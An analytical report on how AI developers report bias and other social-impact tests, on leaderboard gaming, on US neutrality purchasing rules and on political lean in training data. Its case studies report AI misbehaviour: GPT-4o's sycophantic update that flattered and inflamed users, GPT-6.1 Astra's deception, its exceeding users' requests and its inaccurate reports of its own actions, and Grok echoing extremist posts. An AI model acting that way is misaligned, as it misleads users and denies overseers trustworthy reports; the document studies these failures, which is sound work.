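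Excluding the zeros as a rough correction, the release reports average about 1.7 overall and about 2.1 on bias. So developers who report on bias typically give a concrete result, and much of the gap comes from those who publish nothing. There were no third-party reports on labour to compare, presumably because outsiders can rarely find out who labelled a company's data or what they earned.

The scale measures only how fully a developer describes a test, so a high score doesn't mean the test was good. A company gets a 3 for describing a poor test at length but a 1 for summing up an excellent test in a vague sentence. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing, model cards rarely show how much repeating a test with different random settings changes the result. *Position* also recommends that developers publish how often the model refused to answer. This matters because a model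 that declines most questions about ethnic groups has few chances to give a stereotyped answer.

Scores differ widely between developers. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects in its release reports, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI scored 0 on every subject for all three of its models.

Nonprofit developers and companies both averaged 0.56 for the detail of their reporting, whereas nonprofits should do clearly better if competition for customers were the main cause of thin reporting. Nonprofits gave much more detail about environmental impact (1.33 against 0.59) but less about bias (0.50 against 0.76). One possible reason, which an employee of a for-profit startup suggested to the researchers, is that nonprofits have less money for testing. Nonprofits also compete on benchmarks, even without customers to win. The comparison doesn't rule out crowding out, but it suggests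 that the profit motive is only part of the explanation.

### Has reporting declined?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers now report less than they used to, especially on bias and environmental cost. Combining their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives these yearly scores for release reports:

| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | All seven subjects |
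|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The yearly average can fall even if no developer changes how much it reports. Many more models came out in 2024 than in 2022, and a newcomer that publishes nothing lowers the average as much as an established company that stops reporting. Following the same developer over time gives better evidence of a real decline. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models, OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Each of these comparisons rests on a small number of releases.

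The latest figures don't fit a steady decline. The average for all seven subjects was 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest since early 2022, then rose to 0.66 in the third. The bias average rose from 0.32 to 1.09, the highest since the beginning of 2023. Only 11 models came out in the third quarter, so one report scoring 3 instead of 0 on bias would raise that quarter's bias average by 0.27. The rise may have occurred only because several thorough developers happened to release models that summer. The low spring average is likewise weak evidence that reporting was collapsing.

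Environmental reporting did not recover, falling from 0.27 to 0.18 between the same two quarters. Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the decline, because developers had published such figures before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

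The average overall score on the index, which rates how much AI companies disclose about their data, models and users, also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues revised the 100 questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But among companies rated in both years, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

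The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants them to ask about neutrality. But a developer that is open in general may still pay little attention to social effects. Writer averaged only 0.14 in the study by Reuel and colleagues, though they scored just one of its models.

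### Capability benchmarks and responsible-AI benchmarks

Unlike these scores, *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, compares how developers treat capability with how they treat responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness, privacy and similar aims. It covers seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1.

Almost all the developers published results on the main capability benchmarks, such as GPQA for science and SWE-bench Verified for programming. The researchers also looked for results on nine responsible-AI benchmarks, but found none for most combinations of model and benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the nine. Stanford HAI had already pointed out this gap in its 2024 and 2025 reports.

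Even so, Stanford HAI notes that leading developers test their models internally and hire or assign people to provoke bad behaviour, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. The table also covers only nine named benchmarks, so it leaves out, for instance, the political-bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Wan and colleagues likewise found that companies tend to publish tests of risks as well as capabilities, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them.

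The two kinds of benchmark therefore differ partly in how easily results can be compared across developers, which still matters for crowding out. Buyers can compare most leading models on capability because almost all of their developers publish results from much the same tests. They can't compare them on fairness if each developer uses its own test or publishes no results. A company that did excellent work on fairness would then find it hard to prove that it was ahead.

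Developers are only partly to blame for the lack of shared tests, because fairness depends heavily on how people use a model. A measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for medical diagnosis.

### What ten interviewees said about motives

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people for 45 to 90 minutes each in September and October 2025 to find out why developers leave so much out. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and those contacts' referrals. The interview plan was to show participants charts of the reporting trends before asking what caused the trends, which may have encouraged people to explain a decline they would not otherwise have noticed.

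The clearest support for crowding out comes from an interviewee who designs models at an American company, who said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the builder would predict something close to this, since work that nobody rewards doesn't get done. The remark covers running tests as well as publishing them, so if it is accurate, some of the gaps in the documents are also gaps in the testing. But it is one person's account of an industry with dozens of developers.

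Other interviewees gave reasons that have less to do with competition. An employee of a French company said that most kinds of social effect lack meaningful tests and that new ones take a long time to design. Someone at a nonprofit mentioned a shortage of research staff. Both problems could arise because money goes to capability instead, but a small organisation might be short of staff whatever its priorities.

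Companies seem to hide their environmental impact more than neglect it. An interviewee at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Such a company may know exactly how much electricity it uses. More staff would not lead it to publish the figure, but a legal duty to disclose it probably would.

Developers still measure some social effects despite competition. They and third parties covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, most consistently. The model designer said that it gets very intensive testing, especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic. A university researcher said that companies fear for their reputations and already treat toxic language as a business risk, while stereotypes and unequal performance are less likely to embarrass them. Another company employee said that sensitive content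 is easier to define and measure. Developers thus appear to test for social harms when the tests are manageable and a failure would damage their reputation or business. They could also test for political tilt if it regularly caused public embarrassment or lost sales.

The model designer also said that companies give bias reasonable attention but do not make it a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay." The two most striking remarks in the study therefore come from the same person. "Downplay" could mean either testing for bias less or talking about it less.

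On either reading, the designer was describing political pressure, not competition for higher benchmark scores. Its effect may also depend on the kind of bias. The interviews began about two months after the White House announced that it wanted "ideologically neutral" AI from its contractors. Under that pressure, a company might publish less about stereotypes while testing more for political tilt, and the "bias" scores in release reports would reflect only the first change.

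## Product releases and purchasing rules where the pressures were visible

Published reports show which tests a developer ran, but rarely what its managers did when the results conflicted. OpenAI has described one of these decisions in detail, because it had to explain why it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after the release began. Other releases in 2025 and 2026, and a set of US purchasing rules, also show companies under pressure to favour one aim over another.

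### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, sycophantic models pursue people's approval, sometimes by exploiting quirks in how people judge answers instead of giving better ones. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

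The problem came from post-training, in which OpenAI scores a model's practice answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects which answers become more probable. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

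Invented numbers show how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user asks what the model thinks of a poor business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Main signal | Users' thumbs | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Suppose each change adds 20 percentage points to the weight given to thumbs ratings. With either change alone, the honest answer scores much higher than the flattering one. With both, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and training makes it more probable. A company that tests each change separately would miss this.

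OpenAI tested the combined update, and its automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

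OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It released the update because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong decision.

This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the builder predicts, since OpenAI favoured the measured qualities over the unmeasured one. But it favoured popularity with users, which is different from capability. OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a deadline, so its account is better evidence that a company can put numbers ahead of judgement than that competition caused the mistake. A company does have some reason to leave competition out of such an account.

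Sycophancy also matters for neutrality. A sycophantic model may tell both a supporter and an opponent of a higher minimum wage that they are right. A test that compared only how helpful the two answers were would show no lean. The model would still fail at neutrality under OpenAI's definition of political bias, published later in 2025, which lists escalating a user's language as a fault.

OpenAI reduced much of the harm on Sunday night by rewriting the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised a choice of default personalities, because one could not suit all of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

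More importantly, OpenAI committed to treating deception, hallucination (invented facts), reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. OpenAI did not mention political tilt in any of these changes, but it did promise better tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave.

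The quick repair suggests that flattery was not an unavoidable side effect of some gain in ability. But OpenAI did not publish capability scores for the versions before and after, so the case doesn't show whether there was a technical trade-off.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27 versions

Meta released its Llama 4 models in the same month. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked high on LMArena (then Chatbot Arena), the leaderboard based on visitors' votes. The ranked model, which Meta had described as an experimental chat version, differed from the one it released to the public. LMArena said afterwards that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

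Before releasing Llama 4, Meta also had 27 private versions on LMArena's main leaderboard and another 16 on its leaderboard for models that interpret images. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that LMArena let a few companies test several versions anonymously and publish only the score they preferred. Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic laboratories, and they suspect that most developers did not know private testing was possible.

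Every score is partly luck, so a company that may discard its worse scores can turn the winner's curse to its advantage, even if all its versions are equally good:

expected score of the best of N versions > expected score of any one version

whenever N is at least 2. Singh and colleagues checked this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, which was the point of the test. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

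The gain is larger when the versions differ. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the process, but their paper gives inconsistent estimates of the gain. One passage gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Developers often finish with several candidate models that are good at different things, and a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one they release. Neutrality could suffer without anyone deciding against it, because a company that chooses by votes will drop the most even-handed candidate if it gets slightly fewer votes. Nobody has shown that this happened with Llama 4. The study counted Meta's private versions but did not compare their politics.

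Competition for votes can also divert effort from capability. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data in which they raised the share of leaderboard conversations from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Companies with many models on the site collect more of these conversations. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of them, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

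Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few votes. Their interest in the result is a reason to be cautious about their broader complaints of favouritism, but not about the arithmetic. They recommend that LMArena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to a small number of versions at a time, such as three.

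Meta also addressed political tilt while it was competing for votes. It said in its Llama 4 announcement that all leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics", as quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), and that Llama should be able to explain both sides of a dispute. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on debated topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*. Meta also put unequal refusals at under 1% and said that strong political lean was half as common as in Llama 3.3 and about as common as in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as interest.co.nz reported.

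These figures count against the simplest version of crowding out, in which a company in a close race has no time for neutrality. They also fit an earlier argument, since a company can count refusals and strongly slanted answers fairly easily. Meta did not report whether its model chose facts fairly or, as interest.co.nz noted, in which direction the remaining lean pointed.

Meta's motive is in dispute. Experts told Axios that the company seemed to be catering to the American right's campaign against "woke" AI more than pursuing neutrality. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* contrasts Meta's concern about left-leaning answers with the much larger body of research on AI systems that discriminate by race, gender and nationality. If the experts are right, Meta worked on its model's political tilt in response to political pressure rather than customer demand. A company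 that responds to such pressure may stop once the people applying it are satisfied, even if the model is not yet neutral.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, the version of xAI's Grok that answers posts on X began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process, and that the new prompt instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then began to publish Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

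Because the prompts were now public, outsiders could see that in early July xAI added an instruction for Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. The company later blamed different instructions, which had been active for about 16 hours. They included directions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said these led Grok to echo extremist posts when it should have refused.

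The published instruction may be to blame, as the timing suggests, but xAI's explanation is at least as plausible. An instruction to match the tone of a post resembles OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, since both make a model more likely to repeat what the people in a conversation already think. Nobody outside xAI can test the two explanations properly without running the same model with and without each instruction.

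In either case, a few sentences changed Grok's political behaviour within days, which is hard to explain as a by-product of work on capability. According to the company, somebody made the May change to produce a particular political answer. Developers' choices also seem to matter over longer periods. When Brookings tested seven chatbots, Grok was the only one that had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

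There is slightly more evidence of crowding out in xAI's releases. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the antisemitic posts. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that xAI published no system card with it. A later card acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail about remedies, and an updated card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". So neither the scandal nor the lack of a system card delayed the release of a more capable model. However, xAI may have tested the model without publishing the results.

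### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchase

The US government has tried to give developers a financial incentive to make language models neutral. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets two conditions for any language model that a federal agency buys. On December 11, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how to apply the conditions.

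The first condition, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second is "ideological neutrality". Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers to suit an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Limiting this rule to intentional bias leaves a large gap, because a model can become biased without anyone intending it. The exception for judgments that users can easily find out about resembles Fisher and colleagues' idea of a biased model with a published account of its bias.

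Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report answers that break the rules. All new contracts for language models must include the two conditions. Agencies should add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and no later than the point at which they use an option to extend a contract. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

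At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use of the model
- a model card, system card or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules

None of these has to contain a test of political neutrality. A vendor could supply all four using a model card like those Reuel and colleagues scored, most of which reported nothing even on stereotypes. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign law. The memorandum advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as the model's parameters.

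The Department of Energy (2026) went further in an acquisition letter with the same title, dated May 8. Its standard contract clause prohibits a system from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behaviour. This part of the clause omits the word "intentionally", so unintentional bias would also breach the contract. The contractor must test for political bias on questions the government has approved, using paired prompts where feasible. It must also check compliance every year and give notice of model changes likely to affect neutrality.

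If a contractor fails to comply with the rules, the department can demand a correction at no extra cost. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. For now, the letter excludes the department's management and operating contracts, which cover most of its national laboratories, because applying the rules to research is complicated.

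If officials read the clause literally, a truthful answer about vaccines could violate it, because the answer disadvantages the viewpoint of people who reject them. The Department of Energy also requires factual, grounded answers, but its clause doesn't specify which requirement takes priority when the two conflict. A cautious contractor might choose false balance or train the model to avoid such questions.

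Hickok, of the advocacy group the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticised M-26-04 in March 2026 for letting vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier budget office memorandum required independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat that requirement for language models. Users' complaints may also go only to the vendor, which then decides whether to act on them. The Energy Department's clause partly addresses these objections because the government approves the test questions and can demand the results, although the contractor still runs the tests.

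Hickok's other main objection is that the rules may miss the biggest contracts, because most leading developers had signed theirs before the memorandum existed. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI's contract cost $1. At these prices, withholding payment as a penalty would hardly threaten a developer. Losing access to millions of government users, or a place in later and larger contracts, would presumably worry it much more.

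### Whether the neutrality rule is partisan

Critics argue that the order is partisan because of which biases it mentions. According to *AI Meets DEI*, a legal explainer, the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat" to reliable AI, and lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that distort models. The order's examples cover the same topics (Federal Register, 2025). In one, a model refuses to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but makes them for other races. In another, a model answers that a user should not "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

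A company could reasonably infer that officials will look for left-leaning answers and overlook right-leaning ones. Its safest response would then be to move its model to the right of neutral. Brookings warns that political pressure to make chatbots more conservative, as a way to win favour with the administration, would fundamentally undermine trust in them.

The best reply is that the binding definitions treat both sides alike. M-26-04 requires nonpartisan tools and does not repeat the order's list of left-wing concepts, and the Energy Department's clause protects every party and viewpoint. The examples are real faults if they happened as described, since a model that celebrates some races and refuses to celebrate others fails a simple paired-prompt test. Defenders can add that the government is acting as a customer. Under the order, the federal government should be hesitant to regulate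 how models work in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

Grok is the most obvious test of whether an equally worded rule is equally enforced. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's, told the budget office that buying Grok broke the president's order. They cited Grok's claims about South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet Hickok reports that, as of March 2026, the administration had imposed no such repercussions and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform that serves more than three million people.

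This suggests that enforcement was weak, but it is less clear that enforcement was one-sided. To show that it was, critics would need to find a left-leaning model that agencies had punished for comparable faults. The government may also have bought a version of Grok with different instructions from the one on X, and the public can't see how that version behaves. But the order was supposed to provide a remedy for exactly this kind of answer, so companies watching the case may have learned that the penalties are less harsh than Kratsios said.

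### A capable model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had described as "state-of-the-art" in software engineering, science and other work (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Astra was due in October and would have appeared in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The decision suggests that OpenAI does not always put capability rankings first.

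Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond users' requests without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

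With GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and staff who sensed a problem had no measurement to weigh against users' approval. By September 2026, the company had measurements of the problem and a rule that allowed bad behaviour to block a release. One decision can't prove that the rule caused the change, but it is what one would expect if OpenAI had kept its promise.

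OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence about neutrality. The company had strong commercial reasons to hold back a model that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work, because such a model could delete a customer's files or hide a failed task. Writing slightly better essays for one party does no such visible damage, and no developer is known to have shelved a leading model for its political tilt.

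We also can't estimate from cases like these how often developers put capability or popularity first. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Only one became a public case, and outsiders don't know whether testers had similar doubts about the others. A political lean is probably even less likely to become public. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because each could see it in a single conversation, but they can rarely detect a lean toward one party that way.

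## What political content the training data contains

A political tilt that a model learns from its training text is hard to trace, because the text can run to billions of documents and most companies keep it secret. Ceron and colleagues therefore studied models whose training data is public. In all six datasets they examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones.

Nobody seems to have planned the political content of the training data. According to *Olmo 3*, the benchmarks that guided its developers' choice of text prioritised science, medical knowledge, mathematics and programming. A few cover the humanities and social sciences, but none measures political balance.

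### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The study covers three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Their developers trained them on largely separate collections of text, so a political lean in all three could not come from one shared dataset.

The pretraining datasets are too large to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Olmo's main dataset and 200,000 from each of the others. They used reservoir sampling, which reads a dataset once and gives every document the same chance of being selected. They left out the code and mathematics sections, then removed non-English documents. The percentages below therefore describe ordinary English text, and the political share of the complete datasets is presumably smaller.

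Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider a text's vocabulary ("death tax" suggests the right, "estate tax" the left), the policies it supports and whether it omits one side of an issue. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label counted.

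Olmo's main pretraining dataset, Dolma 3, shows how the results arise. After the removals, its sample contained 473,837 documents, of which the models labelled 18,196 left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning:

left-leaning share = 18,196 ÷ 473,837 = 3.84%

right-leaning share = 10,260 ÷ 473,837 = 2.17%

ratio = 18,196 ÷ 10,260 = 1.77

The same calculation for all six datasets gives:

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
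|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo fine-tuning set | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo preference set | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

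On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents took a political side. The post-training data contains less political content but leans more strongly to one side. Some of that lean may come from examples that teach the assistant to be polite. One group of political documents in the fine-tuning set shares the words "request", "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", and a response that politely declines to mock a minority could well count as left-leaning.

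The two models that labelled the documents missed a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text, so the real leftward lean is probably larger than the table suggests. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already classified, the models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. They did better on 145 documents from Olmo training data, finding 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. If the models missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates as in the news articles, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents there would be about 2.25.

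False alarms are harder to correct for. In the news test, the models gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. Their false alarm rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because they gave political labels to only 6% of the Dolma 3 sample. But neutral documents are so numerous that wrongly labelling even 1% of them would account for about a sixth of the documents labelled political.

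As another check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. In the three datasets that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the documents they could match to an outlet on their list. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) counted as left-leaning, and they checked only documents that the two models had already labelled left or right.

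Equalising the number of left- and right-leaning documents in the Dolma 3 sample would mean removing only 7,936 left-leaning documents, or 1.7% of the total. That seems unlikely to noticeably weaken a model's mathematics or coding, although the deleted documents might contain useful facts. Ceron and colleagues did not test this by training a model on balanced data, and they do not recommend balancing it. They want developers to document what the data contains so that others can trace a model's behaviour to its source.

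### Positions on eight policy issues

A ratio for a whole dataset is a poor guide to any single issue, because the two sides partly write about different things. Minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy were more prominent in the left-leaning documents, and taxation, Christianity, guns and abortion law in the right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues therefore also measured each dataset's position on eight policies. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, decided whether a document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither, and the researchers calculated

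stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

A stance of +1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the stance is 622 ÷ 1,056, or +0.59. The dataset's counts for all eight policies give these stances:

| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Stance |
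|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| More social welfare | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy (alliances, trade) | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order (policing, surveillance) | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
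| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

All eight stances lean left, but to very different degrees. The two sides are nearly equal on migration, while critics of free-market policies outnumber supporters by almost three to one. A model trained on this text would probably continue an argument for a higher minimum wage more easily than one against it.

The formula excludes neutral documents, so a dataset could score +0.59 on an issue even if most of its documents on that issue were balanced. It also doesn't separate values from evidence, since a text may favour cutting emissions partly because it reports climate science correctly.

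Some of the judgements are difficult even for people. Two annotators who read 200 documents agreed closely on environmental protection but only moderately on budget cuts. When GPT-5.4 mini labelled the same documents, its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) averaged 78% across the eight issues and was lowest for law and order, at 69%.

### What quality filtering changes

Developers' quality filters are an obvious suspect for the lean, because they compare web pages with a reference set of good text that may have a lean of its own. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that the common type of filter would ideally assign to a page:

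score = p(reference) ÷ [p(reference) + p(web)]

Here p(reference) is how probable such a document is in the reference set, and p(web) is how probable it is in the web collection. The developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction. A page scores well if it resembles the reference set and differs from typical web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity in style or subject.

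Style and subject can have political associations. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested the filter used for GPT-3 on American high school newspapers and found that it favoured writing from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *AboutMe* (2024) found that the choice of reference text can make a filter favour certain subjects, such as news and media. Cities and highly educated areas in the United States mostly vote Democratic, so one might expect filtering to move a dataset to the left.

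Ceron and colleagues found no such movement when they compared four pretraining datasets. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated, have higher ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents than Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3. All four datasets lean the same way on all eight policies. The strength of the stances varies most clearly on foreign policy and free-market economics, where it differs by a factor of about two between the less curated and more curated pairs.

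Filtering could change the strength of a stance without reversing it. Suppose a filter keeps half of RefinedWeb's documents in favour of environmental protection and three-quarters of those against. About 420 documents in favour and 163 against would remain, and the stance would fall only from +0.59 to +0.44. To reverse it, the filter would have to keep opposing documents almost four times as often as supporting ones. There is no obvious reason why a filter that responds to style and subject would do that, since both sides produce polished reports and careless forum posts.

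The explanation works less well for migration. The numbers there are so close that a filter could reverse the stance by treating the two sides slightly differently, yet the stance did not reverse in any of the datasets. Perhaps the filters treated both sides alike on that issue. Filtering may also have had little to do with any of these differences, because the datasets come from different sources and years. A better test would apply one filter to one collection and classify the documents before and after.

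Choosing data for ability does not seem to require a stronger political lean. The main pretraining dataset had 2.75 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in Olmo 2 and 1.77 in its successor, Olmo 3, assuming that Ceron and colleagues classified both in the same way. Olmo 3 is also more capable. Its 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9 on the developers' combined mathematics tests, compared with 53.9 for its predecessor. The developers changed much else between the two versions, so this is only weak evidence against a technical trade-off.

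### How closely the models follow their data

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues tested the models' positions on the same eight issues, using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. One statement, for example, proposed making childcare free for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated version, combined these with 12 sets of instructions and asked for 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The repetition matters because a model that agrees with both a statement and its negation has no real position.

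The models' stances and those in their training data had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Where the data leaned strongly, the model usually did too. The correlations for the Olmo models ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and Falcon2's was 0.88. Pythia's was only 0.66, with a margin of error that includes zero, because the model gave so many unusable answers.

Olmo's base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, so most of the pattern was present before post-training. Stances were stronger in the fine-tuning set than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and stronger in the preference set on three. Researchers still disagree about which stage creates the tilt, and this comparison can't resolve this because only Olmo, of the three families, has data available for every stage.

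Eight issues are also very few for a correlation. For Falcon2, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98.

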